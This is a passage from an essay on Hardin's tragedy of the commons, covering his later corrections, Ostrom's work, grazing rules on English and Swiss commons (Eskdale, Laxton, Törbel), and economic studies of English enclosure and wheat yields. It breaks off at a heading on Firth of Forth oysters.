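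State ownership could fail badly too. Nepal's government, alarmed by the loss of trees, nationalised the country's forests in 1957. Many had belonged to villages, and the villagers, having lost control of them, began cutting down trees before someone else did. Deforestation sped up, and in 1976 the government began experimenting with restoring communal rights.

Feeny and colleagues concluded that the type of ownership doesn't by itself predict the outcome. Their cases refute a claim that ruin is inevitable, since one lasting exception is enough to do so. But the cases can't show how often communities succeed, because they aren't a random sample, and researchers are more likely to study an ingenious system than a failed one. The review also lists common causes of breakdown, including population growth, new markets and seizure by powerful outsiders.

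The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom did the most to turn such cases into a theory. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, some of which their users had run for long periods and some of which they had failed to manage. She found that people who share a resource often write their own rules, watch one another and punish those who cheat, without a private owner or a government doing it for them. Much of her work concerned the conditions that help them succeed, such as clear boundaries and penalties that start small. She shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009.

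### The missing word

Hardin's earliest known correction comes from a 1980 speech, in which he said that a decade of discussion had led him to a "better wording" of his central idea: "Under conditions of overpopulation, freedom in an unmanaged commons brings ruin to all." The 1968 version included neither the word "unmanaged" nor the condition about overpopulation. The socialist writer Ian Angus quotes the speech in *Once again on 'The myth of the Tragedy of the Commons'* (2008), a reply to Hardin's defenders. Hardin developed the speech into a book, *Filters Against Folly* (1985). There he defined a commons as a resource with "free and unmanaged access", which makes the phrase "unmanaged commons" redundant, and contrasted it with private and "socialized" property.

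Hardin publicly corrected himself in 1988. That September the writer John Reader argued in *New Scientist* that true commons had restricted entry and regulated use, and so had kept exploitation within sustainable limits. Hardin replied in a letter on 22 October. According to the World Socialist Movement's *Uncommon Tragedy*, a 1992 article by Robin Cox, Hardin said that his title should have been "The Tragedy of the Unmanaged Commons". Cox thought this conceded almost everything, since commons are usually managed.

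Three years later Hardin used the new title for a book chapter, *The Tragedy of the Unmanaged Commons* (Hardin, 1991), in which he answered the historian Arthur McEvoy, who had written of "the commons myth". McEvoy had pointed out that English farmers met twice a year to plan the use of their land and penalise anyone who took too much, and that immigrant fishermen in California tightly controlled their catch. Hardin accepted that the criticism "has merit", but said that he and Lloyd had both assumed scarcity and no management, whereas McEvoy's farmers and fishermen were managing access. He preferred to speak of a "commons model", and said that whether any real case fitted it was "of only secondary importance".

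The chapter also concedes that sharing can work in small groups. The Hutterites, a Christian sect in north-western North America, farm in colonies that hold goods in common. Hardin reports that this works for colonies of roughly 60 to 150 people, but that in larger ones more members avoid work. He concludes that shame can restrain people in groups below about 150, while larger groups need formal government. In 1968 he had allowed an exception only for sparse populations. Angus objects that the Hutterites don't rely on shame alone, because each colony elects an executive council and has an assembly of its baptised men. If so, the colonies are better evidence of what a small self-governing community can do than of what happens without rules.

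Hardin briefly mentions another exception. He writes that Alaska's fur seals had prospered for nearly a century because Russia and the United States jointly managed the breeding grounds. The two countries had agreed on limits with each other, as two herdsmen might, without a private owner or single government running the commons.

The Ostrom Workshop's *Subject bibliography on the tragedy of the commons* lists a one-page piece by Hardin from 1994 in *Trends in Ecology & Evolution*, again titled "The Tragedy of the Unmanaged Commons". Hardin (1998) published the correction in *Science* itself thirty years after the essay, in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*. He called the omission of "unmanaged" his "weightiest mistake", but added "to judge from the critical literature", so it is unclear whether he thought so himself. He also said that he and Lloyd had analysed only "a subset of commons",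 those where people feel free to help themselves. He still thought the essay's message was true. A managed commons, he wrote, is either socialism or private enterprise and may succeed or fail, but in an unmanaged one "ruin is inevitable".

Hardin's Econlib entry is undated, but its reading list includes Ostrom's 1990 book. In it he acknowledges that stinting protected some of England's common pastures, and he calls these managed commons "the logical equivalent of socialism". He repeats that an unmanaged commons "inevitably ends in ruin", but then allows that one may work well if there is no scarcity. He leans towards private ownership as a remedy. He would let people own the fish in a given area and sue anyone who encroached, and he expects private road owners to reduce congestion by charging tolls.

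The entry opens with satellite photographs from 1974, which showed an irregular dark patch of 390 square miles in northern Africa. Investigators found a fenced private ranch with plenty of grass, surrounded by devastated land. The owners grazed one-fifth of the ranch each year and rested the remainder. Hardin credits private property for the difference. But by his own account the land outside was open to any nomad with a herd, so the photographs show a managed ranch beside open-access land. They don't show whether a pasture that a community owned and rested in the same way would have done as well.

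### How much the correction changed

Hardin's defenders can say that only his title needed correcting. The 1968 essay already calls the pasture "open to all", and it uses "commons" for a free-for-all in other places too. When the town of Leominster, Massachusetts, covered its parking meters for Christmas, Hardin wrote that it had "reinstituted the system of the commons", although the town owned the street throughout and only the limit on parking had changed. He also says that a bank robber treats the bank as a commons. In this vocabulary, abolishing a commons means starting to regulate it, and a stinted pasture, where the number of animals is limited, isn't a commons.

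The essay's last page is harder to defend in this way. Hardin writes there that a commons is justifiable, if at all, only at low population density, and that people abandoned the commons in food gathering by "enclosing farm land". But many of the pastures that English landowners enclosed already had rules. If Hardin meant only unregulated land, most of this history is irrelevant to his argument. In a 1977 passage that Angus found, Hardin says more plainly that the Enclosure Acts "put an end to the tragedy of the commons" in this part of agriculture. That is a claim about England, which he didn't need to make if he was only exploring a model. Even the Econlib entry explains "common" as "not privately owned", which again includes the stinted pastures.

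The defence is right about the pasture example but not about the essay as a whole. Hardin's reasoning only ever applied to open access, as a careful reader in 1968 could have seen, but he used it to condemn shared ownership in general. Adding "unmanaged" removes the support for that conclusion. Angus overstates the opposite case when he says that Hardin regarded a managed commons as a contradiction in terms. That fits the 1985 definition, but in 1991 Hardin asked how to achieve "the successful management of the remaining, deteriorating commons" and hoped that nations would turn the atmosphere into a managed commons.

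The correction leaves Hardin with a narrower claim, that people will ruin a scarce resource if nobody regulates its use. Few of his critics would deny it, and Feeny and colleagues found that the evidence on open access largely supports it. The remaining dispute is over whether the users would start to regulate the resource themselves. Hardin's herdsmen watch the grass disappear and go on adding cattle. Feeny and colleagues think that after several bad years the herdsmen would probably meet, restrict entry and set limits, though they might fail. Hardin's arithmetic doesn't rule this out, because it shows what each man will do under the existing rules, but not whether the men together will change them. The correction weakens his case for restricting births less than his account of English farming, because few people in 1968 could have claimed that parents were already regulating one another.

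His remedies hardly changed. In 1968 he proposed selling the national parks or keeping them public and rationing entry, and in 1998 he was still offering private enterprise or socialism. Feeny and colleagues point out that his phrase "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" describes a village with a stint and a fine rather well, although he seems to have had governments in mind. He could fit the village into his scheme only by calling it socialist. A government that sees only these two options may overlook the rules villagers already have. Nepal nationalised its forests eleven years before Hardin wrote, so he can't be blamed for that. But Cox quotes a 1987 article by the economists Vink and Kassier on livestock projects in sub-Saharan Africa, many of which were based, openly or not, on the tragedy of the commons. The projects tried to replace communal tenure with private tenure, and Vink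 and Kassier found "a pervading sense of failure" among them.

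## How English and Alpine commons limited grazing

Hardin took his pasture from Lloyd, who was writing about the commons of England, so English records are the obvious place to check whether real herdsmen could add animals as they pleased. Buck (1985), in *No Tragedy on the Commons*, published under the name Susan Jane Buck Cox, argued that they could not. An English common was open only to people who had inherited or been granted the right to use it. She concluded that the commons were a policy that "succeeded in its time", not an inherently flawed way to use land. She also blamed their decline partly on widespread abuse of the rules. This weakens her title a little, because commoners who often exceed a grazing limit have something like Hardin's problem.

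Historians have since learned much more from the records of manor courts, which regulated farming on English estates. Eskdale, a sheep-farming valley in the Lake District, has a set of grazing rules from 1587 and court verdicts from 1678 to 1859. Törbel, a village in the Swiss canton of Valais, has written agreements about its common land from 1483 onwards.

### Who could graze

An English common usually had an owner, often the lord of the manor, and the commoners held rights to take some of what grew on it. Gerrard and Jones, in *Property and Commons*, describe these as private property rights, which normally belonged to whoever owned a particular holding nearby. Most people entitled to graze animals either had land in the open fields, the large unfenced fields that villagers farmed in strips, or lived in cottages that carried a common right.

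Living in the village did not by itself give someone the right to graze animals on the common. In 1670 the court at Bausley, on the Welsh border, ordered that no inhabitant without a right of common should turn out any animal. Healey (2015) quotes the order in *Co-operation and conflict*, a study of English commons between 1500 and 1700. Gateward's Case, a common-law ruling of 1607, had already undermined claims based on residence alone.

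Winchester and Straughton (2007), in *Eskdale*, describe similar boundaries there. The tenants of Eskdale and neighbouring Miterdale had no rights on the commons of Wasdalehead, which belonged to the same manor. A few people from the lowlands held personal grazing rights without having a farm in the manor, but these could be quite specific. In 1578 William Robinson paid 8d in rent for grass for eight beasts. (A shilling, written s, was 12 pence, written d, and a pound was 20 shillings.)

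Törbel was stricter than England, where a newcomer with money could often buy a farm and its grazing together. Netting (1976), in *What Alpine Peasants Have in Common*, describes an agreement of 1 February 1483 in which 22 residents barred outsiders from the alp (the high summer pasture), the forest and other common land. An outsider who bought land in Törbel got no common rights with it, and the people who already had rights decided whom to admit. Netting, an American anthropologist, thinks the villagers closed the community because of population pressure, not on orders from outside.

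### How many animals

In both places, the basic rule was that a commoner could graze only as many animals in summer as his own holding could feed through the winter. English lawyers called this wintering rule "levancy and couchancy". Törbel wrote it down for cows in 1517, with severe fines for breaking it, and still enforced it when Netting studied the village in the 1970s. In Eskdale it was the general rule for tenants' animals, and the manor court confirmed it several times.

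The rule works because a cow eats all year and the common feeds it for only part of the year. Törbel's alp lies above 2,000 metres, where the grass grows too thinly to mow for hay, so the winter hay came from private meadows lower down. Anyone who wanted another cow on the alp therefore needed enough meadow to feed it from autumn to spring, and he alone had to provide it. The extra cow would still take grass from everyone else's, as in Hardin's example, but its owner could no longer get nearly all of the gain while bearing only a small fraction of the burden.

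Without the rule, a man could buy cattle in spring, fatten them on the common and sell them in autumn. Healey notes that the rule also restrained large graziers who kept animals in several manors. Tenants could get round it by buying hay, so in 1736 the Eskdale court banned them from buying more than five shillings' worth of winter fodder. In 1720 the court had recorded a fine against a man for oppressing his neighbours by bringing in hay from another village, though somebody later crossed the entry out.

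The weakness of the wintering rule is that it limits the herd by the supply of hay, not summer grass. In the earlier example of nine herders, the pasture was worth most with 50 animals on it, but the herders acting separately would stock it with 90. The rule would hold the herd at 54 if each herder could make hay for six animals, but would allow all 90 if each could make hay for ten. Törbel's farmers increased the yield of their private land with irrigation and manure, so in principle they could have wintered more cows without the alp growing any more grass.

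In a footnote answering Hardin, Netting says that Törbel avoided the tragedy by a "democratic decision based on sound awareness of the ecological consequences". The villagers may well have had that awareness, but the rule of 1517 doesn't show it, since people who cared only about fair shares could have chosen the same rule. The campaigning magazine The Land (2009) says that in pre-industrial farming, probably only a few wealthy farmers could keep enough animals through the winter to overstock a pasture. If so, winter itself did much to limit grazing, and the rule mattered mostly for people who could afford to get round it.

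A stint directly set the number of animals a commoner could graze. According to Campop (2025), a Cambridge research group on the history of population, stints tended to replace the wintering rule over time. A cottage right was commonly for two cows and perhaps six to ten sheep, while a farmer in the open fields might be allowed to graze one cow for every 30 acres. In 1591 a survey of the Duchy of Lancaster's southern estates recorded the grazing customs of 29 manors. Healey counts 21 that used only stints and three that stinted sheep but not cattle. The other five set no number, and all were forest manors, where the commons tended to be larger. They come closest to Hardin's pasture, but even there the right to graze belonged to the tenants. Healey also warns that "without number" in such documents was probably often shorthand for the wintering rule.

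Wasdalehead had stints, although the rest of its manor did not. They were counted in cattlegates, each of which entitled a commoner to graze one cow or 15 sheep. Anyone who exceeded his stint owed 6d per cattlegate to neighbours who had grazed less than theirs. This could have worked as a market in grazing, but the price stayed at 6d. In a dispute of 1807, an injured party claimed that a cattlegate was worth ten times that. If that was right, a farmer with plenty of sheep gained by exceeding his stint every year and paying the 6d charge.

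Winchester and Straughton (2010), in *Stints and sustainability*, argue that pressure on grazing was only one cause of stints. Some stints in northern England began as paid grazing on private forest land, an arrangement closer to renting than to conservation. A fixed number was also easier to sell than a right under the wintering rule. That rule tied the right to a farm, because the farm's hay determined how many animals the owner could graze, but a stint for four cows could pass to someone with no land in the village.

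### When and where they grazed

Eskdale's rules of 1587, drawn up by 24 sworn tenants, divided the common into three kinds of pasture. Milk cows grazed the lower slopes behind each farm. In spring, the other cattle and the horses went to Burnmoor, a low saddle in the fells around a small lake, and they had to leave within a fortnight of Michaelmas, 29 September. Sheep went to the high fells, where each farm or group of farms had its own area, called a heaf, and a set route to it. Three farms, for example, shared a heaf called Hardrigg on the western side of Sca Fell.

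The heafs did not limit the number of sheep, but they changed the herdsman's calculation. If sheep stayed on their own heafs, a farmer who put too many on Hardrigg did most of the damage to his own flock and two others, instead of spreading it over the whole valley. The fells had no fences between heafs, so this depended on shepherds keeping the flocks apart. The Eskdale court heard cases about people driving sheep at the wrong time of year and about "hounding", or chasing them with dogs.

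The University of Nottingham's *Grazing, pasture and common land* describes how the grazing calendar at Laxton, a Nottinghamshire village with open fields, had to fit around the crops. When the harvest was in, the church bell rang and farmers could drive their animals onto the wheat stubble, where they stayed until 15 October. The animals then moved to the stubble of the spring-sown field. Cows and horses left for their winter barns on 23 November, but the sheep could stay until the following October because that field would lie fallow. The common meadows opened on 1 August, after the haymaking, and closed on 1 November, before the ground became wet enough for hooves to damage it.

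### Counting, seizing and fining

Eskdale's manor court generally met once a year, in April or May, with a jury of 12 to 14 men. It appointed officers for the coming year, including hedge-lookers, who inspected boundaries, and pounders, who shut stray livestock in a pound. The pounders also counted animals in winter, because the size of a farmer's winter herd determined his summer allowance. An order of 1694 required them to inspect every man's beasts around 24 January and again on 1 March. These inspections made it possible to detect a farmer who turned out more animals in May than the pounders had seen in March.

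Other manors had more officers. Castlerigg and Derwentwater, also in the Lake District, had about 22 a year in the late sixteenth century, besides 14 jurors, though some of them supervised the market and the leather trade. According to Healey, an officer reported the offender, and if the jury agreed, the court usually imposed a fine. Officers could also impound animals that were grazing illegally, but this could be dangerous. When Matthew Todd tried to drive Richard Sheppard's sheep off a disputed hillside in Westmorland in 1576, Sheppard beat him with a long spiked staff. In 1621 William Harding of Broughton Gifford, in Wiltshire, refused to tell the overseers of the fields how many sheep he had, and they had to use force to get his flock to the pound.

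Laxton's court rolls record routine fines for breaking the grazing rules. In 1663 the court fined a man 1s 6d for putting cattle on a cornfield before the corn had gone. In 1667 it fined another 5s for keeping more sheep on the common in summer than he had maintained in winter, and in 1682 it fined someone 3s 4d for tethering more horses than his rights allowed. These entries show that people broke the rules and were noticed, but not how many other offenders escaped notice. Winchester and Straughton also caution that a fine in Eskdale's records doesn't prove the offender paid it.

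Eskdale's jurors seldom wrote about the condition of the grass. They described overstocking as a breach of custom or a wrong to the common and to the neighbours who shared it. Winchester and Straughton think the jurors took it for granted that the pasture should be kept healthy, but that fair access was a central concern of the rules.

In Törbel a handful of men herded the whole village's cows on the alp, milked them and made the cheese, while everyone else cut hay. An extra cow must have been hard to hide in a single supervised herd. Households could also regularly judge the state of the alp, because the owners walked up on Sundays to look at their animals, and worn-out pasture soon reduced the milk and cheese from each cow. Sheep owners in Eskdale had no such weekly check on their pasture, because their animals were scattered over high ground.

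### Changing the rules

When grazing came under pressure, the Eskdale court usually restated the old limit and raised the penalty. Many tenants had fenced in the cow pastures they received in 1587, and some went on putting as many cattle as before on the land that remained unfenced. In 1701 the court told the pounders to check each man's cattle and horses within six days of 2 February to prevent overstocking. Most fines stayed between 1s and 6s 8d for generations, but the penalty for breaking the wintering rule rose from 21s in 1736 to £1 19s 10d in 1749, just under a manor court's customary maximum of 40s. The court may have kept repeating the rule because it was in constant use, or because people kept ignoring it. Winchester and Straughton suspect that a lapse or a dispute prompted at least some of the orders about counting.

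Laxton's juries issued new grazing regulations in 1686, 1688, 1789 and 1821. A parish meeting drew up the by-laws of 1871. The rules of 1908 cut the allowance on the village's two small commons from 20 sheep to 10 for each right. Some commoners agreed by-laws among themselves rather than through a court. Healey cites examples from Leigh Shaw-Taylor's chapter in *The Management of Common Land in North West Europe* (2002), which Shaw-Taylor edited with Tine De Moor and Paul Warde.

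Villages did not act entirely on their own, either. *Statute and Local Custom* (Winchester 2010) describes a series of sixteenth-century statutes affecting common land that lords' courts enforced. Disputes also went to the royal courts, particularly when two villages claimed the same pasture and neither trusted the other's jury. These commons fit badly into Hardin's choice between private enterprise and socialism, since the land had a private owner, the users helped make the rules, and the state backed some of those rules.

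Törbel produced a code of 24 statutes in 1531, which 60 men accepted on behalf of their own families and nine others. Its subjects included alp grazing, cattle disease, damage by livestock and the settlement of disputes. To relieve the pressure on grazing, a group of residents with no grazing rights on the village's alps had also raised 850 Bernese pounds in 1514 and bought an alp about 70 kilometres away. That alp became communal property within 50 years.

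The villagers owned their meadows, grain fields, gardens and vineyards individually, and traded them. Between 1400 and 1833 the community repeatedly bought or exchanged private plots in or beside the alp and added them to the common pasture, the reverse of the history Hardin told. Netting explains the division between private and common land by how people used it. A garden or a good meadow gives a dependable yield from a small area, and its owner can improve it. The alp gives little grass per acre, and the best grass may be in different places at different times, so cattle need a large unfenced range. Dividing the alp would have meant building fences and paying several sets of herders. His explanation fits the rest of the canton, where, according to a 1932 book, about 95 per cent of alpine pasture was communal.

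Both sets of rules lasted. When Eskdale's commoners formed a new association in 1967, one of its secretary's first tasks was to get a copy of the 1587 award. Swissinfo reports that Swiss corporations still manage common farmland by clear rules, especially in the mountains. So many academics have studied Törbel that one expert called it "the over-researched village". Tobias Haller and colleagues write that Netting's work there had a major influence on the debate around Ostrom's *Governing the Commons*. They also find that such corporations have managed alpine pastures and forests for several centuries, so Törbel is not unusual. However, the rules' long survival is weaker evidence that they protected the pasture than a record of the grass would be.

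### The people without rights

Rights of common were unequal, and many poor people had none. With a stint of one cow for every 30 acres, a farmer with 120 acres could graze four cows, and a labourer without land could graze none unless he lived in a cottage that carried a right of common. The wintering rule had much the same effect, since a family without a meadow had no hay to feed a cow through the winter.

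Historians disagree about how many people this left out. Books such as Jeanette Neeson's *Commoners* (1993) argue that access was wide. Shaw-Taylor's *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2001) examined ten settlements in the south and east Midlands and found that most labourers there had no common rights even before Parliament enclosed the land. Campop, where he did this work, says nobody had properly tested the older belief that nearly all labourers had rights. Ten settlements in one region are too few to answer the question for all of England. Healey's position, which is compatible with both findings, is that where commons survived, most people probably had some access, such as gathering fuel, but relatively few may have had the much more valuable right to graze animals.

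In some places the commons did serve the poor. Laxton reserved its two small commons for the tenants of particular cottages who had no land in the open fields. On part of the Norfolk coast, according to collective-action.info's *Commons*, people thought common rights existed mainly to support landless cottagers and the poor.

Elsewhere the courts tightened the rules against poorer residents as the population grew. In 1542 Great Horwood, in Buckinghamshire, limited cottagers to two cattle, a mare and a calf. In the same decade Millom, in Cumberland, banned lodgers and squatters from grazing any animals. The jurors who made such orders decided both how many animals the pasture could carry and who could graze them. They were generally established tenants, and Healey thinks the larger landholders may have had more than their share of seats.

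### Hardin's premises against the rules

Hardin's first premise is a pasture "open to all", which neither Eskdale nor Törbel had. But a closed group can still overgraze, as the nine herders did, so the fact that these commons restricted entry does not by itself refute his argument.

He also expects each herdsman to "try to keep as many cattle as possible on the commons". Eskdale's records suggest that some men did try, since the court had little reason to ban bought hay unless somebody was buying it. Hardin was right about the motive but wrong to assume that herdsmen could act on it freely, because a commoner who wanted more animals had to find more winter feed, acquire another stint or cheat.

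Hardin's pasture example has no grazing limits, so there is nothing to monitor. Once a limit exists, someone has to count the animals, and Hardin could fairly object that this only moves the problem. Every commoner gains from strict enforcement, but only the pounder, who seizes the sheep, makes an enemy of their owner. English manors dealt with this by making the work an office, usually held for a year at a time. At Dibden in Hampshire, the job of hayward rotated among the more valuable houses from 1664, so each of their occupiers could expect both to do the job and to be policed by a neighbour doing it.

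Penalties are the least certain part of the English system. In 1749 the Eskdale court threatened a fine of £1 19s 10d for breaking the wintering rule. The next year it fined a man only 6s 8d for putting animals from outside the manor on the common, then halved the fine to 3s 4d, about a twelfth of the sum it had threatened. By the Wasdalehead complainant's figure, grazing for one cow was worth about 5s in 1807, when prices were much higher. If it was worth half that in 1750, the fine exceeded the gain from one extra cow but not from two. The man also had to go on living among the neighbours who had reported and fined him, a further penalty whose weight can't be measured from the court rolls.

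## Overstocking, enclosure and what the historical record cannot show

Eskdale's fines were so low that a man who grazed several cows too many may have come out ahead even after paying. Many people who described English commons blamed the bare pastures on cheating or a lack of rules. In a passage that The Land reprints, Lloyd asked in 1833 why the cattle on a common were "puny and stunted" and why the common itself was "so bareworn" compared with the enclosed fields beside it. Banner quotes Walter Harte, who complained in 1764 that the owners of large herds used up all the grass by early summer. Thirty years later, Arthur Young said he had to count commons as waste land, however rich their soil.

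None of these men was a neutral witness. Harte and Young wanted enclosure, and Lloyd was illustrating a theory and named no particular common. Still, anyone who lived near a common could see whether its cattle were smaller than those next door, so it is hard to believe that the writers invented the whole problem. But a bare common was not necessarily overstocked. If farmers enclosed the best land first, the land left in common would have looked worse under any rules.

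### Which commons had no limit, and who overstocked them

In 1786 Townsend complained about commons "without stint", which seem to have been a minority. Clark and Clark (2001), in *Common Rights to Land in England, 1475–1839*, used land owned by charities as a sample of the whole country. They estimate that 27 per cent of England's land was common in 1600, and that most of this was stinted and closed to people without formal rights. Common waste that the landless poor could use, probably the closest England came to Hardin's pasture "open to all", made up only 4 per cent of the country and was mostly low-quality land.

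A stint was no use if powerful people ignored it. The writers who complained of overstocking mostly blamed men with large herds, which makes sense given the cost of winter feed. The Land suggests that such men also overstocked to make the common look worse, so that it would be easier to argue for dividing it up. This would be hard to prove, since a court roll would record the same offence whether the motive was greed or discrediting the common.

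Lords of the manor could also crowd a common by enclosing part of it, which left less grazing for the same number of cattle. A statute of 1235 allowed this if the lord left enough for his tenants. According to the University of Oxford's teaching case study *Enclosing the English Commons* (2022), lords often took land whether or not the law allowed it.

Buck blames the decline of the commons on abuse of the rules, land reform and the industrial revolution. Where the abuse went so far that nobody enforced the rules, the common was unmanaged in practice, and Hardin's corrected argument applies to it.

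### What the court rolls leave out

Nobody knows how many commons were ruined or taken over by a landlord. At Stuntney, near Cambridge, a landlord gradually acquired so much land that farming became almost impossible for everyone else. Eskdale has nearly three centuries of grazing records partly because its common lasted that long. A village that ruined its pasture in 1550, or sold it to one landlord, had no later court to keep records. The well-documented commons are therefore mostly the ones that survived, and historians can learn from them that self-government could work, but not how often it did.

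The rolls are also a poor guide to how well people kept the rules and how many animals they grazed. Eskdale's pounders counted cattle in winter, and the court recorded the offenders it caught, but neither the counts nor the court records give the size of the summer herd.

Even a complete count would not be enough, because a pasture can survive for centuries and still be badly overgrazed. In the earlier example, nine herders who each pursue their own interest end up with 90 animals worth 900 in all, when 50 animals would have been worth 2,500. The pasture doesn't collapse and the herd stays at 90 year after year, so a historian who found the village's records would see a common that lasted.

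Most of the complaints describe this kind of waste, not the ruin that Hardin predicted. By Blith's valuation, a pasture in common yielded about 30 per cent of what it could, compared with 36 per cent for the nine herders. The sheep rot he complained of kept coming back, so some sheep must always have remained. Critics who point out that the commons lasted for centuries answer Hardin's claim that ruin was inevitable, but they don't answer Blith's complaint about waste.

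The economist Robert Allen (1982), in *The Efficiency and Distributional Consequences of Eighteenth Century Enclosures*, tested whether the commons had become worthless, as Gordon's theory predicts for open access. If they had, a farmer would have paid nothing for the right to use one. Using figures that Young had collected from 231 farms on his tours of England in the late 1760s, Allen estimated that a farmer could afford about 6 shillings more in yearly rent for an acre that came with the right to graze one sheep. That is close to the yearly profit on a sheep kept on a common, which was 5.8 shillings by Young's own figures.

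Allen did not know how many sheep each farm was entitled to graze, so he used the number it had. His estimate may therefore partly reflect the profits of keeping sheep at all. The estimate also rules out only total waste, since a farmer would pay for the right to keep an animal even on the nine herders' overgrazed pasture, where each animal is still worth something.

### How the commons ended

If overgrazing had destroyed the commons, we would expect their users to have abandoned them or asked for help. In most places, the people who asked for change were landowners who expected higher rents. McCloskey (1972), in *The Enclosure of Open Fields*, counts some 5,000 acts of Parliament and at least as many voluntary agreements that replaced open fields, commons and waste with separate private plots between 1700 and 1850. The agreements left few records, so historians know mostly about the acts.

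*The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) describes how landowners obtained an enclosure act. The landowners in a parish hired a lawyer to draft a bill and sent it to Parliament with a list of every owner, the value of his land, and whether he agreed. Parliament generally expected the owners of three-quarters or four-fifths of the land, by value, to be in favour, though it sometimes accepted less. If the bill passed, commissioners, usually three, heard claims and divided the land. Before this procedure, a whole parish could enclose only if every landowner agreed.

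Consent to enclosure was weighted by the value of each owner's holdings, so a few large owners could overrule many small ones. A labourer who had always cut fuel on the common without a legal right had no say. Landowners could also seek enclosure for reasons unrelated to the condition of the pasture. Viscount Bolingbroke tried to enclose King's Sedgemoor, in Somerset, to pay off his gambling debts. The chairman of the committee considering his request seems to have been a friend of his, and wrote that the scheme would free "Bully" of all his difficulties.

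Historians disagree about how typical Bolingbroke was. The University of Oxford case study calls corruption "endemic". Heldring and colleagues report a consensus that there was little of it, and cite the historian William Tate, who found that members of Parliament sometimes, but not systematically, went out of their way to help friends with estates. Tate had studied the proceedings in several counties, which is better evidence than Bolingbroke's case alone. But the procedure could favour large owners even when everyone followed the rules.

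Enclosure was expensive. Lawyers, surveyors, commissioners, fences and new roads cost at least £12 an acre on average, so a farmer with 20 acres might owe £240, almost five times what such a farm earned in a year. Many small owners sold their land. In Northamptonshire, the number of small landowners fell by 21 per cent in parishes after enclosure but did not change in parishes that stayed open, according to research cited in a Cato Institute brief (2023). Landless people who had used the common generally got no compensation. At Barton-upon-Humber, in Lincolnshire, three families owned 63 per cent of the parish after enclosure. They included a couple who had owned the tithes, a tax on farm produce, and received land in exchange.

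### Whether enclosed land grew more

Defenders of enclosure could accept all this and reply that enclosure gave the country more food. Heldring and colleagues cite Young, who compared yields before and after enclosure and argued in 1808 that enclosure had raised wheat yields by half.

Allen reached a very different result using Young's own farm data. The 27 open farms grew 24.5 bushels of wheat an acre and the 159 enclosed farms grew 22.5, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The other 45 farms had both kinds of land. The open farms also looked more efficient overall, but that difference largely disappeared once Allen allowed for rainfall, warmth and common rights.

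Yet landlords often doubled their rents when they enclosed. Allen argues that this was because open-field tenants had been paying much less than their land was worth. After all costs other than land, an open farm had £2.16 an acre left over. Of this, £0.73 went to the landlord and £0.21 to tithes and taxes, and the farmer kept £1.22. On enclosed farms the farmer kept only £0.24. Enclosure acts almost always cancelled existing leases, which gave landlords the chance to ask for more. If Allen is right, a rise in rent shows that landlords gained, but not that the land produced more. In *Enclosure and the Yeoman* (1992) he credits small open-field farmers with a considerable share of the growth in English farm productivity since the Middle Ages. Heldring and colleagues quote his later figure for wheat yields, which were 1.9 per cent higher in enclosed parishes than in open ones.

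They distrust such comparisons because parishes chose whether to enclose. Many that never went to Parliament had already enclosed much of their land by agreement and taken whatever gains there were, so comparing them with parishes that did go understates the benefits of Parliament's enclosures. They also doubt Young's sample, some of which he arranged at the York races. Allen had already answered this objection by arguing that Young believed in enclosure, so if he chose his farms unfairly, he would probably have chosen good enclosed ones.

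Heldring and colleagues estimated enclosure's effect on harvests by using local differences in how often Parliament approved it. A committee made up mainly of local members examined each bill, and about a fifth of bills failed. For each parish, the researchers calculated the share of petitions from the 350 nearest parishes that had succeeded. Parishes in areas where petitions usually passed were more likely to enclose. If the committees' strictness had nothing to do with local farming, any extra wheat in those areas must have come from enclosure.

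They applied this to wheat yields from 1836 surveys of about 3,600 parishes, 1,163 of which Parliament had enclosed. They estimated that enclosure raised yields by 45 per cent, with a wide margin of error, from roughly 8 to 82 per cent. The estimate applies only to parishes whose decision to enclose depended on their chances in Parliament. For the average parish, they calculated an effect 75 to 78 per cent smaller, or about 10 to 11 per cent.

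| Comparison | Wheat yield on enclosed land, relative to open |
|---|---|
| Young (1808), before and after enclosure | 50% higher |
| Allen (1982), farms from Young's tours | 8% lower, possibly by chance |
| Allen (1992), parishes | 1.9% higher |
| Heldring and colleagues, parishes swayed by their chances in Parliament | 45% higher |
| Heldring and colleagues, average parish | about 10–11% higher |

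The method's weak point is that neighbouring parishes share soil, weather and markets as well as members of Parliament. Heldring and colleagues control for soil and location, and repeat the calculation without the nearest parishes. The estimated effect persists until they have removed about 100 of the 350, then falls to zero. This could be because the more distant parishes had different committees, as the researchers would expect, or because local conditions were producing part of the effect.

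The two sides disagree less than their figures of 45 per cent and 1.9 per cent suggest. Allen's 231 farms were on light soils suited to turnips, and Young visited them around 1770, before Parliament had passed most of the enclosure acts. Allen allows that heavy land that needed draining may have gained more from enclosure. Heldring and colleagues also found that enclosure raised rents on charity-owned plots by about 25 per cent, which they convert to a productivity gain of only 7.5 per cent. They prefer the yield figures, but a modest average gain fits most of this evidence better than a large gain or none.

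Enclosure's effect on inequality is less disputed. Heldring and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns land of equal value and 1 if one person owns it all. Enclosure raised it by 0.22, in a sample where the average was already 0.74. Allen measured income rather than land and also found that large owners gained most.

*Commons Sense* (Clark 1998) gives a reason to doubt that the gains from enclosure were large. Common property rights were widespread in English farming for at least 600 years. If enclosure was as profitable as alleged, owners passed up 15 per cent of their potential income for generations. The once-required unanimous agreement and the cost of enclosing may explain some of the delay, but smaller gains would also explain it.

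None of the yield figures measures overgrazing, because wheat grew in the open fields on strips that belonged to individual farmers, who each harvested their own. The same objection applies to the historian Harriett Bradley's argument in *The Enclosures in England* that centuries of open-field farming had exhausted the soil. If she was right, the farmers had worn out ploughland whose crops they did not share.

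Heldring and colleagues think open fields held yields back because a farmer needed his neighbours' agreement to change his crops. The whole village's animals grazed the stubble after the harvest, so if one farmer sowed turnips on his own, other people's cattle would have eaten them. After enclosure he could plant what he liked, and the parishes that Parliament enclosed did take up turnips and better crop rotations. This is a real drawback of common rights, but it is nearly the opposite of the one Hardin described, in which herdsmen suffer because nobody can stop them from doing as they please. Heldring and colleagues present their results as evidence against collective management, but say they cannot separate the effect of private ownership from the effects of other changes that came with an enclosure act, such as better roads.

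### The oysters of the Firth of Forth

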